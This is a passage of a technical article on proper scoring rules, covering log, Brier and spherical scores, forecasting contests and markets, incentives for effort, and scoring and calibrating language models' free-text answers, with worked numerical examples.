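Suppose there are three possible answers and the first is right. One forecaster reported 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another reported 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first does better under the log score, with −0.693 against −0.734, because 0.5 is more than 0.48. The second does better under the negative Brier score, with −0.406 against −0.500, because the Brier score penalizes 0.5 on a single wrong answer more than 0.52 divided between two. The spherical score agrees with the Brier score. We can't judge from a single outcome which forecast was better on average. If the third answer had been right, the first forecaster's log score would have been minus infinity.

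A weaker kind of locality allows more rules. For forecasts of a continuous quantity, Parry and colleagues let the score depend on the slope and curvature of the probability density at the outcome, as well as its height. Unlike the log score, the new rules can be used when the distribution is known only up to a constant multiplier.

Dawid and colleagues find similar rules for discrete outcomes, where the score depends on the probabilities of neighbouring values. They use one to estimate the number of fish in a lake, including those never caught. Suppose researchers catch, tag and release fish 100 times, and end up with 80 different fish, 64 of which they caught only once. Maximising the log score requires solving an equation numerically, but a rule that compares only neighbouring counts gives a simple estimate. The estimated average number of catches per fish is (100 − 64)/80, or 0.45, so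 the lake holds about 100/0.45, or 222 fish. Such methods are less useful for language models on ordinary text, because the models normalise their token probabilities at every step.

### The case for locality

Bernardo had a philosophical reason to want a local rule. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) quotes his view that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability they attach to the immediate neighbourhood of the true value.

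Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a more practical case. He calls a rule implausible if a forecast can score worse than another despite giving the outcome arbitrarily many times more probability. The log score never does this, because doubling the outcome's probability always raises the score by the same amount. The Brier and spherical scores can both do it. For example, with 100 possible answers, one forecaster might give 0.05 to the right answer and 0.95 to a wrong one, while another gives 0.01 to every answer. The first gives the right answer five times as much probability but scores lower on both rules, with a negative Brier score of −1.81 against −0.99 and a spherical score of 0.05 against 0.10.

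In one of Du's examples, forecast A is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forecast B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. If the outcome is 1.4, A's density there is about twice B's, but B gets the better spherical score. In another, the forecasts are two bell curves that lie far apart, and the outcome falls far out in the nearer curve's outer tail. The farther curve gives this outcome almost no probability but still gets the better quadratic score, the version of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Du remarks that the developer of that forecast would be hoping for an outcome that the forecast had almost ruled out.

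These results are not obviously mistakes. The forecaster who put 0.95 on a wrong answer was badly misleading, and anyone who acted on her forecast would probably have done worse than someone who acted on the uniform one. A rule that measures the harm from acting on a forecast has to account for how much probability each wrong answer received. Du's definition measures a forecast's merit by the probability it gave the outcome, which someone who rejects locality would not accept.

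His argument about interpretation does not depend on it. If one predictor's average log score is 0.693 higher than another's, it gave the outcomes twice as much probability on average, in the sense of a geometric mean. Nobody needs to know the true probabilities to say this. A difference of 0.1 in the average Brier score has a clear meaning in terms of distance from the true distribution, but that distribution is normally unknown. (The fruit growers offer another interpretation for yes-or-no questions, though only if their costs resemble those of real users.)

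For continuous quantities, Du adds that the choice of units should not affect a comparison. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other. The difference between two forecasts' log scores is the same whether they are scored on speed or on power. The usual rule for numerical weather forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), lacks this property. It adds up, over every value x, the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x. In Du's example, when the wind speed falls between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS on speed and the other has the better CRPS on power.

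The CRPS gives credit for being close to the outcome, which a local rule cannot do. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of two forecasters who assign the same probability to the number of goals scored in a football match, but the second also gives substantial probability to numbers far from the result. Their log scores are equal, but the second forecaster's CRPS is worse. Du disputes how far this advantage goes, because a forecast with two humps and a gap between them gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands at the median, which may be in the gap, where the forecast gave no probability. The advantage doesn't apply to answers such as A, B and C, which have no natural order and so cannot be closer to or further from one another.

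### The case against the log score

Reinhard Selten, an economist who derived the quadratic score from a set of axioms in 1998, objected that the log score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a billion, and the event happens. Both were wrong in much the same way, and few people could say what evidence would favor one number over the other. Their Brier scores are almost identical, but their log scores differ by 6.9, about as much as if one had given the right answer half the other's probability on ten separate questions.

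Errors in the answer key make this worse. Suppose a key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions contains one mistake. A cautious predictor always gives 99% to the answer that is really right, while a bold one gives it all but one part in a billion. The bold predictor has the better average negative Brier score (−0.00100 against −0.00108) but the worse average log score (−0.0207 against −0.0146), and nearly all of its log loss comes from the one faulty question. That loss is arguably fair if the aim is to predict the key, because the predictor should have allowed for mistakes in it. It is much harder to defend if the aim is to find out which predictor knows more about the world, since the result then depends on a clerical error.

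A bounded score limits how much any one question can lower a predictor's average. It also makes statistical comparison easier, because an average of bounded scores converges predictably, whereas an overconfident predictor's average log score can look excellent until a confident forecast turns out wrong. (A later section covers the separate danger of an unbounded penalty when a model also chooses the answer.) To bound the log score on yes-or-no questions, organisers can treat any forecast below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%, which makes the worst possible score −4.61. The rule stays proper because this only sets the weight w(t) to zero outside that range, but a forecaster no longer has a reason to distinguish 0.5% from 0.01%.

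The argument changes somewhat when a rule is used to fit a model rather than grade a finished forecast. Maximising the log score is maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as asymptotically optimal under mild conditions. With enough data and a model that can represent the truth, no ordinary method makes better use of the observations. Parry and colleagues note that estimates from other proper rules usually still converge on the right answer but may be less efficient, and that some offer protection against unusual data in return. In practice, models are imperfect and data sets contain errors, so the theory does not settle which rule will work best. A later section describes an experiment that trained forecasting models with five rules.

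### Opposite rankings of imperfect forecasters

Every strictly proper rule ranks the true distribution first, but different rules can rank the others differently, as the regrets in the table show. Take one question with a true probability of 50% and two with a true probability of 1%. Forecaster A says 40% on the first and gives the true probability on the other two. Forecaster B gives the true probability on the first and says 0.1% on the other two. Under the log score, A's total regret is 0.0204 and B's is 0.0281, so A ranks higher. Under the Brier score, A's total regret is 0.01 and B's is 0.00016, so B ranks higher.

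More data would not resolve the disagreement. These are expected scores, so repeating the questions would only make both rankings more certain. Waghmare and Ziegel say such disagreement is unavoidable and that the rule needs to suit the application, because it determines when one imperfect forecast counts as better than another. Here, the choice depends on whether a tenfold error about rare events matters more than a ten-point error about an even chance.

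Du compares two forecasts of an outcome that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both have the right mean, but one is too wide, with a standard deviation of 2, for example, and the other is too narrow, with a standard deviation of one half. The wide forecast does better under the log and quadratic scores, the narrow one does better under the CRPS, and their expected spherical scores are equal. Du warns against concluding that any of these rules favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

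If two predictors are both calibrated and one has all of the other's information plus more, every proper rule gives the better-informed one an expected score at least as high as the other's. The better-informed predictor's probabilities average out to the other's, and since G is convex, the average of G over those forecasts is at least as high as G at their average. In the earlier example, where half of the questions carried a clue, seeing the clue raises the expected negative Brier score from −0.620 to −0.375, just as it raised the expected log score. Proper rules disagree when the predictors are miscalibrated, or when each knows something that the other does not.

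### What forecasting platforms use

Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open, where volunteers forecast world events, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score. Metaculus explains that one of its main goals is to forecast consequential tail events, for which it considers log scores better. ForecastBench, a benchmark launched in 2024 to compare language models with human forecasters, adopted the Brier score. Because that score is bounded, a model that wrongly answers 0% loses a limited amount instead of falling to the bottom of the leaderboard.

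Metaculus does not publish raw log scores as its main results. In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its older points system with Baseline and Peer scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat prior, which gives every answer the same probability. For a yes-or-no question it is

Baseline score = 100 × [ln p − ln 0.5] / ln 2,

where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Someone who says 70% scores 100 × (−0.357 + 0.693)/0.693, or +48.5, if the event happens, and −73.7 if it doesn't. If 70% is the true probability, the expected score is +11.9. These figures apply to a forecast that stands for the whole life of the question, as Metaculus normally averages over time.

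The log score penalizes errors heavily near the extremes. On this scale, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 1.3 points if she is right and loses 332 if she is wrong, so the move raises her expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.4%.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, because Baseline scores don't account for how hard the questions are. It is 100 times the average difference between her log score and each of theirs. If she said 70%, two others said 60% and 50%, and the event happened, her log score is higher than theirs by 0.154 and 0.336, so her Peer score is 100 × (0.154 + 0.336)/2, or +24.5.

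Neither adjustment changes which report maximises a forecaster's expected score on a question. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome leaves the best report unchanged. The flat prior is fixed in advance, and the other forecasters' scores do not depend on what she reports, provided they do not copy her.

For questions about quantities, the log score uses a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the score can be positive and in theory has no upper limit. In practice, Metaculus caps the score by restricting how sharp a forecast can be, according to its *Scores FAQ*. If the outcome falls above or below the question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster placed on that side, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

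## Contests, payment and effort

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report her beliefs if she only wants to maximize her expected score on a single question. In practice, she may dislike risk, compete for a prize, expect to report again, or have to decide how much work to put into the question.

### Payment in money

Suppose an employer pays the log score at $1,000 a point, on top of a salary, and the forecaster believes there is a 90% chance of rain. If she reports 90%, she loses $105 when it rains and $2,303 when it doesn't. If she reports 75%, the losses are $288 and $1,386. Her expected loss rises from $325 to $398, but a risk-averse person may accept that to avoid the risk of losing $2,303.

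Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A common choice is u(x) = −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If the employer pays the log score at b dollars a point, a forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected utility proportional to

−[p × q^(−αb) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^(−αb)].

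Setting the slope in q to zero gives the best report:

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1 + αb)).

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give this solution in an equivalent form. Someone with α = 0.001 per dollar would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss for $100. At $1,000 a point, αb is 1, so she reports the square root of her true odds. If she believes the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%, she reports 3 to 1, or 75%. At $100 a point, she would report 88%.

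They also prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly proper rule leads risk-averse forecasters to move their reported probabilities for yes-or-no questions towards 50%. Lowering the stakes does not always reduce this shift, because for some utility functions it is the same at every scale. A base salary can reduce it for people who worry less about risk as they get richer. So the earlier result that rescaling the scores or adding a constant leaves incentives unchanged holds only for forecasters who are indifferent to risk.

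With more than two answers, the reports can mislead a decision-maker badly. At αb = 1, the forecaster's best report is proportional to the square roots of the true probabilities, which is the distribution produced by sampling at a temperature of 2. For example, suppose a project will lose $100,000, make $90,000 or make $100,000. If the forecaster believes the chances are 50%, 0% and 50%, she reports exactly those, and the project appears to break even. If she believes they are 50%, 25% and 25%, the project is slightly worse, losing $2,500 on average, but she reports 41%, 29% and 29%, which implies an expected profit of about $14,200.

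Someone who enjoys risk instead overstates their confidence. If their utility is the exponential of the log score, it equals the probability they gave the correct answer, so their best report puts all the probability on the answer they think most likely.

The problem has been known at least since a 1970 article by Winkler and Murphy, which Bickel cites. In Bickel's own comparison of the three standard rules, curved utility changed the reports relatively little, and in many situations it affected the log score least.

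### Payment in lottery tickets

An organiser can avoid the problem by offering one fixed prize and using the score to set the chance of winning it. With the Brier score, a forecaster who reports probability q of rain could win with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If she believes rain has a 90% chance and reports 90%, her chances of winning are 99% and 19%, or 91% overall. Reporting 75% gives her 93.75% and 43.75%, or 88.75% overall. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so the shape of her utility function between those two results doesn't matter, and anyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance.

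The log score has no lower limit, so it needs one before it can serve as a probability. If forecasts must lie between 1% and 99%, the chance of winning can be 1 + (ln q)/4.61, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A 90% forecast of rain then wins 97.7% of the time if it rains and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that this method still requires the prize to be worth the same whatever happens. A farmer who needs the money twice as much after a frost will double the odds of frost in his report, so a belief of 30% becomes a report of 46%. Economists also disagree about how well people handle a chance of winning that itself depends on chance. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert instead construct a scoring rule that limits how far any report can be from the person's true belief, as long as risk aversion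 stays below a known level.

### Contests with one prize

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to the people with the best scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and she thinks the chance of that is 20%. If she says 91% instead, she wins if the event happens, and she thinks the chance of that is 80%. The exaggeration lowers her expected log score by only 0.057 and quadruples her chance of the prize. Her chances of winning are the same under every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, because on a single yes-or-no question all such rules give the higher score to whoever put more probability on what happened.

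*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate probabilities towards 0 or 1, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Real contestants exaggerate deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

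*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead has reason to hedge rather than report honestly, even in a contest with many questions. Suppose she knows that each of 12 independent events has a 90% chance, while her rivals all say 50%. If she says 90% every time, she wins when at least nine of the events happen, and the chance of that is 97.4%. If she says 70%, she needs only eight, and her chance of winning rises to 99.6%. These figures are the same under the Brier and log scores. Hedging lowers her average score, but she has a large lead and can lose it only through a run of surprises, which hurt her score less when her forecasts are moderate. Monroe and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, with the Brier score, near-honest reporting by everyone is never stable, however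 many events there are.

They do find one case where two contestants stay roughly honest. Each must think she has a real chance of winning, and be sufficiently unsure about the other's reports and the outcomes. A long contest can break the first condition, because the gap between a better and a worse forecaster's scores grows until the worse one has no real chance.

### Prizes awarded by chance

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must choose its winner partly by chance if honesty is to be strictly best for every forecaster, whatever she believes and whatever the others report. Without chance, a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

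Their solution builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who paid each forecaster her score minus the average of the others' scores, much as the Metaculus Peer score does. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition (ELF), this difference adjusts each contestant's chance of the prize. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1,

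chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores).

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to one. In the contest between forecasts of 80% and 90%, scored by one minus the squared error, the forecaster who says 80% now wins with probability 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Because she believes the event is 80% likely, she puts her chance of winning at 50.5%. Saying 95% instead would lower it to 49.4%.

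The lottery is fair to honest forecasters, but it rarely picks the best one from a large field. With n contestants, no one's chance of winning exceeds 2/n, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore run a separate lottery for each event and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches one as the number of events grows. Honesty remains optimal if forecasters also believe that one event carries no information about the others. The log score needs a cap in either version, because the chances of winning could otherwise become negative.

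Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used such a mechanism. One reason is that organisers dislike choosing winners at random. Another is the number of events required, which for n contestants grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. Going from 100 to 10,000 contestants would double the number of events needed in an ordinary contest but multiply the number needed with lotteries by 200. A later mechanism matches the ordinary contest's rate by adding noise to the final choice of winner, but its contestants are only approximately honest.

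WOMAC uses no randomness. It scores each forecaster against a combination of her peers' forecasts, weighted by how well those peers predicted the other events. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% does badly in an ordinary contest. WOMAC might instead compare her forecast with a peer estimate of 4%, and she would score well. In tests on real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that if forecasters are scored against the true probabilities, honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest when everyone else is. They have no direct proof for scoring against peer estimates, so WOMAC's incentives are less certain.

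### Markets that pay for improvement

Instead of holding a contest, an organiser can pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule does this with a public probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives

b × (ln new probability − ln old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred, and b sets the stakes. With b = $100, a trader who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains $33.60 if the event happens and loses $51.10 if it doesn't.

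The market can also operate through shares that pay $1 if their outcome occurs. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which has AI agents trade in such a market, gives the price of a Yes share as

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold (the notation there uses η for 1/b). Moving the price from 50% to 70% means buying 84.7 Yes shares for $51.10, which leads to the same gain and loss. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the organiser covers only the improvement from the first forecast to the last. Starting from 50%, that is at most b × ln 2, or $69.30.

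A risk-neutral trader who acts only once should move the price to her own probability, since she cannot change the score of the forecast she replaces. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes her as "essentially facing a logarithmic scoring rule". If she is risk-averse, a larger liquidity parameter b can make her stop further short of her true belief.

Someone who can trade more than once may do better by waiting. Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads. Alice has seen the first coin and Bob the second, and the market starts at 25%. Alice may trade, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice trades honestly at once, she moves the market to 50% or 0%. Bob then knows the answer and takes the remaining profit, so with b = 1 her expected gain is 0.216. If she waits and Bob trades honestly on his coin alone, she can infer his coin from his trade and move the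 market to the correct answer, for an expected gain of 0.347.

Now suppose that the event has an even chance, and that Alice and Bob each have a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Alice earns an expected 0.193 if she trades first but only 0.126 if she waits until Bob has traded, because the market price then already reflects part of the information in her test. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes when each loses value as others are revealed, as here, and complements when each gains value, as with the coins. Traders reveal substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible. In mixed cases they may also mislead each other.

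In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with proving that, under the log score, traders report honestly and at once if their information is independent given the outcome, as with the two tests. He extends the analysis to normally or lognormally distributed signals. Under the log score, reporting honestly at once is optimal when the signals are weakly correlated, but not when the correlation is strongly positive or negative. Under the Brier score, reporting honestly at once is never optimal for a trader who will report again.

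In one of Ban's examples, an expert receives a signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, with a public signal on Monday. Each signal is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so two different signals reveal the exact answer. If she reports on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday. If she waits until Tuesday, there is a 75% chance that she will have seen two different signals and can announce the answer herself.

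Ban considers paying everyone according to the final forecast, which removes the reason to lie but also rewards people who contribute nothing. He prefers to weight each forecast's score by the time it was made, so that traders lose by waiting. In the cases he studies, a steep enough weighting makes traders report honestly and promptly again under both rules, unless one trader's signal and the outcome together determine the other's signal exactly.

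### Paying for better information

So far the forecaster has not had to pay for information. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) ask which rule gives her the most reason to gather more. In their model, she must state the chance that a coin will land heads tomorrow, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips with k heads, her honest estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so five heads in eight flips gives 60%.

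*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, compares this with modern weather forecasting, where meteorologists run between five and 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions. The forecast chance of rain is roughly the share of simulations that produce rain, and each simulation takes computing time.

She stops when another flip would raise her expected score by less than c. When c is small and the coin's true chance of heads is p, this happens after about

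√[p(1 − p) × w(p) / (2c)] flips,

where w is the curvature of the honest expected score, the same weight that defined the beta family. Doubling every payment would obviously encourage more flips, so Neyman and colleagues put the rules on an equal footing. A report of 50% earns nothing, and a forecaster who knew p exactly would earn 1 on average.

If each flip costs 0.0001, the log score leads her to flip about 161 times whatever the coin's bias, because its weight cancels p(1 − p). The Brier score leads to about 173 flips for a fair coin but only 75 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. So the Brier score gives her less reason to investigate unlikely events.

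Neyman and colleagues summarise each rule with an index proportional to the forecaster's expected error when coin flips are cheap. Raising the error to a higher power before averaging gives more weight to large mistakes.

| Rule (lower is better) | Error | Squared error | Fourth power of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.260 | 0.0732 | 0.00644 |
| Negative Brier | 0.279 | 0.0802 | 0.00694 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 0.0889 | 0.00819 |
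| Best possible for that column | 0.253 | 0.0718 | 0.00639 |

When each flip costs 0.0001, the average error is about 2.5 percentage points under the log score, 2.6 under the Brier score, 2.8 under the spherical score and 2.4 under the best rule. Halving the error in this model requires payments 16 times as large, so small differences in error correspond to much larger differences in payment. To match the log score's average error, an organiser would need to pay about a third more with the Brier score, about two thirds more with the spherical score and about 11% less with the best rule, which penalises confident mistakes even more heavily than the log score does.

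The ranking changes if only the largest errors matter. The Brier score is almost optimal for minimizing the 16th power of the error, and the spherical score for minimizing the 128th. The index is exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but simulations with higher costs gave similar results.

Other kinds of effort can favour very different rules. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from optimal. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and can do research that will move her to either 40% or 60%, and the organiser can pay between $0 and $1. With a Brier payment of 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the probability she gave to what happened, the research raises her expected pay from 75 to 76 cents. With a simple bet that pays $1 for naming the right outcome, the increase is from 50 to 60 cents. The bet rewards the research ten times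 as much, but it pays her the same whether she then reports 60% or 100%.

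## Scoring free-text answers

When the reference answer is a text, a language model's log score is the sum of its log scores for the answer's tokens, as in the earlier example of Andrew Wiles:

ln q(answer | question) = Σ ln q(token t | question and earlier tokens).

Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, and the reference answer is "In 1989". The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "In" as the first token, 0.96 to "1989" after "In", and 0.9 to the end token after that. Its log score is −0.693 − 0.041 − 0.105 = −0.839. Most of the loss comes from "In", which has nothing to do with the year. The model may have put most of its remaining probability on the bare answer "1989", which is just as correct, but that doesn't raise its log score.

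### Wording and meaning

The probability of a text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning, so

ln q(text) = ln q(meaning) + ln q(wording | meaning).

Suppose three predictors answer the question about the Berlin Wall, and the person who writes the reference answers always writes "In 1989". The first predictor puts all its probability on the correct year but divides it equally among four phrasings, including "In 1989", so it scores ln 0.25, or −1.386. The second puts all its probability on "In 1989" and scores zero. The third divides its probability equally between "In 1989" and "In 1990", so it scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. The third scores higher than the first even though it gives the correct year only half the probability.

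The log score is still strictly proper for free-text answers, so the best report is the true distribution over texts. Adding up the probabilities of the texts that share a meaning then gives the true distribution over meanings. But a difference between two predictors' scores shows which is more accurate about the facts only if both predict the writer's style equally well.

Wording affects the score more as answers get longer. If an answer has 20 tokens and two equally natural choices at each, even a perfect predictor has an expected score of 20 × −0.693, or −13.9, while doubt between two equally likely facts lowers its expected score by only 0.693 in total. Real text can offer many more choices. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives an example of two next-token predictions in which the most probable tokens, together holding 95% of the probability, have entropies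 of 3.97 and 4.11. These are equivalent to even choices among 53 and 61 tokens, so a perfect predictor would average about −4 at each of those two positions.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described an early version of the problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. A model that picks the most probable option can miss the right answer, "computer", because some of the probability goes to "PC", which isn't on the list. They proposed comparing each option's probability given the question with its probability given only the type of task. This can help a model choose among options, but it doesn't help compare predictors. If a fixed model supplies the second probability, every predictor's log score changes by the same amount.

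*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted synonyms cannot change which option wins if all the unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if one option has probability 0.45, another has 0.30 and the unlisted texts have 0.10, the first option wins even if we assign all 0.10 to the second. But any probability on a synonym of the reference answer lowers the log score.

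One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings with the right meaning and take the logarithm of the total. This is the log score for a forecast of meanings, so it is strictly proper for them. Nobody can list every wording, so people sample answers and count how many have the right meaning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases a model's confidence on 16 sampled answers, which another model groups by meaning. With 16 samples, an answer whose true probability is 10% fails to appear 18.5% of the time, and the logarithm of its share is then minus infinity. A log score computed from samples therefore needs either a floor on the estimated probability or very many samples.

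*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. With one prompt, a model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. With a reworded prompt containing the same information, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The total is 0.60 both times, but if the reference answer is "urgent review", the log score drops from −0.80 to −1.61. Dixon also warns against reading the 0.60 as the probability that the patient needs urgent attention. His method uses a correction fitted on separate cases to convert the totals for each meaning into probabilities of the patient's condition. In the example, it turns 0.60 into 0.51.

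Some questions have several correct answers with different meanings. For example, a person asked to name a planet with rings could say Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune. If reference writers choose evenly among these four, the predictor's best report is 0.25 on each, which gets a log score of −1.386 even though any of the four would be correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) therefore recommends adding up a model's confidence over all the answers it considers valid, instead of using the confidence in its top answer.

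### Calibration over meanings

A model can be well calibrated on the next token but badly calibrated about what its answers mean. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They found that only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Size made little difference among base models, and even those with fewer than a billion parameters did well.

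Calibration did depend on the type of further training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after more training on preferences between pairs of answers. The first two were trained with the log score and were better calibrated than the third, whose last stage of training did not use a proper scoring rule.

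Base models that wrote out their reasoning on maths problems were underconfident. On a set of grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share of the answers was well below 100%. This fits the explanation that a model must be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

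The models that most people use have all had further training. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models from early 2026 on three sets of questions. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that fell in the largest group, using 50 samples. The table gives results for the short factual questions in SimpleQA and the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

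| Model's developer | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: calibration error | Last Exam: accuracy | Last Exam: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% | 0.18 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic | 48% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.44 |
| Google | 61% | 0.17 | 15% | 0.52 |
| xAI | 23% | 0.35 | 7% | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 26% | 0.51 | 5% | 0.67 |

The errors were mostly overconfidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.5% confidence on SimpleQA but was right only 48.2% of the time. As Wang and colleagues stress, the largest group's share measures agreement among a model's answers, and a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The tests used hard questions, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are on easier ones.

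Part of the apparent overconfidence in such tests comes from the measurement. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and we sample ten times. The more common answer in the sample will have an average share of 62%, not 50%, because we picked it for being more common. Wang and colleagues correct for this by using half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share, as in the table. With 50 samples the correction was small, so most of the overconfidence was real.

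### Errors in the reference answers

A predictor trained on reference answers learns to predict what their writers would write. Suppose that 10% of writers think the capital of Australia is Sydney, the rest write "Canberra", and nothing in the question indicates which kind of writer produced the reference answer. The best report is 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney, with an expected log score of −0.325. A predictor that knows the right answer and reports 0.99 and 0.01 has an expected score of −0.470, so it scores worse than a predictor that doesn't know which city is the capital but knows how often writers name each one.

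All strictly proper rules share this target. Under the accuracy reward, a predictor in this example does best by always giving the correct answer, "Canberra". But if 60% of writers made the mistake, it would do best by always answering "Sydney", and greedy decoding from a model trained on the log score would also return "Sydney".

If the same 10% of writers each gave one of 100 different wrong answers, the best predictor would put only 0.001 on each, and its expected score would fall to −0.786. Scattered mistakes lower the score more than a shared misconception does, because the predictor can learn the misconception. But a model that samples its answers would then repeat that misconception one time in ten, whereas no single scattered mistake becomes a likely answer.

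A predictor also has reason to look for signs of who wrote the answer key. If questions with careless spelling are more likely to have wrong reference answers, the predictor gets the best expected score by putting more probability on the error when the spelling is bad, even if it could identify the right answer either way.

The best-known evidence that language models repeat common mistakes, now dated, comes from TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if larger models are better at predicting human text, including its mistakes. However, the researchers had selected many of the questions because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58%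 is a poor measure of how often models repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

The commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested often repeated the same wrong answer. A widespread human error could cause this, but the researchers did not trace where the mistakes came from, and a model can also repeat an error that no person ever wrote.

### Dividing by length

Each extra token can only lower the log score, so long answers usually score worse than short ones. A common adjustment for comparing responses of different lengths, described in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) use this average as one of several rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (the next section covers their experiments). They correctly note that it just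 reweights the answers in the data, but when one question has plausible answers of different lengths, the reweighting also changes which report is best.

Let L(i) be the number of tokens in answer i. The expected reward is

Σ [p(i)/L(i)] × ln q(i).

This is the expected log score with each true probability p(i) replaced by p(i)/L(i). These new weights don't add up to one, but dividing them all by their total fixes that and only rescales the reward. Gibbs' inequality then applies as before, so the best report is

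q(i) = [p(i)/L(i)] / Σ [p(j)/L(j)],

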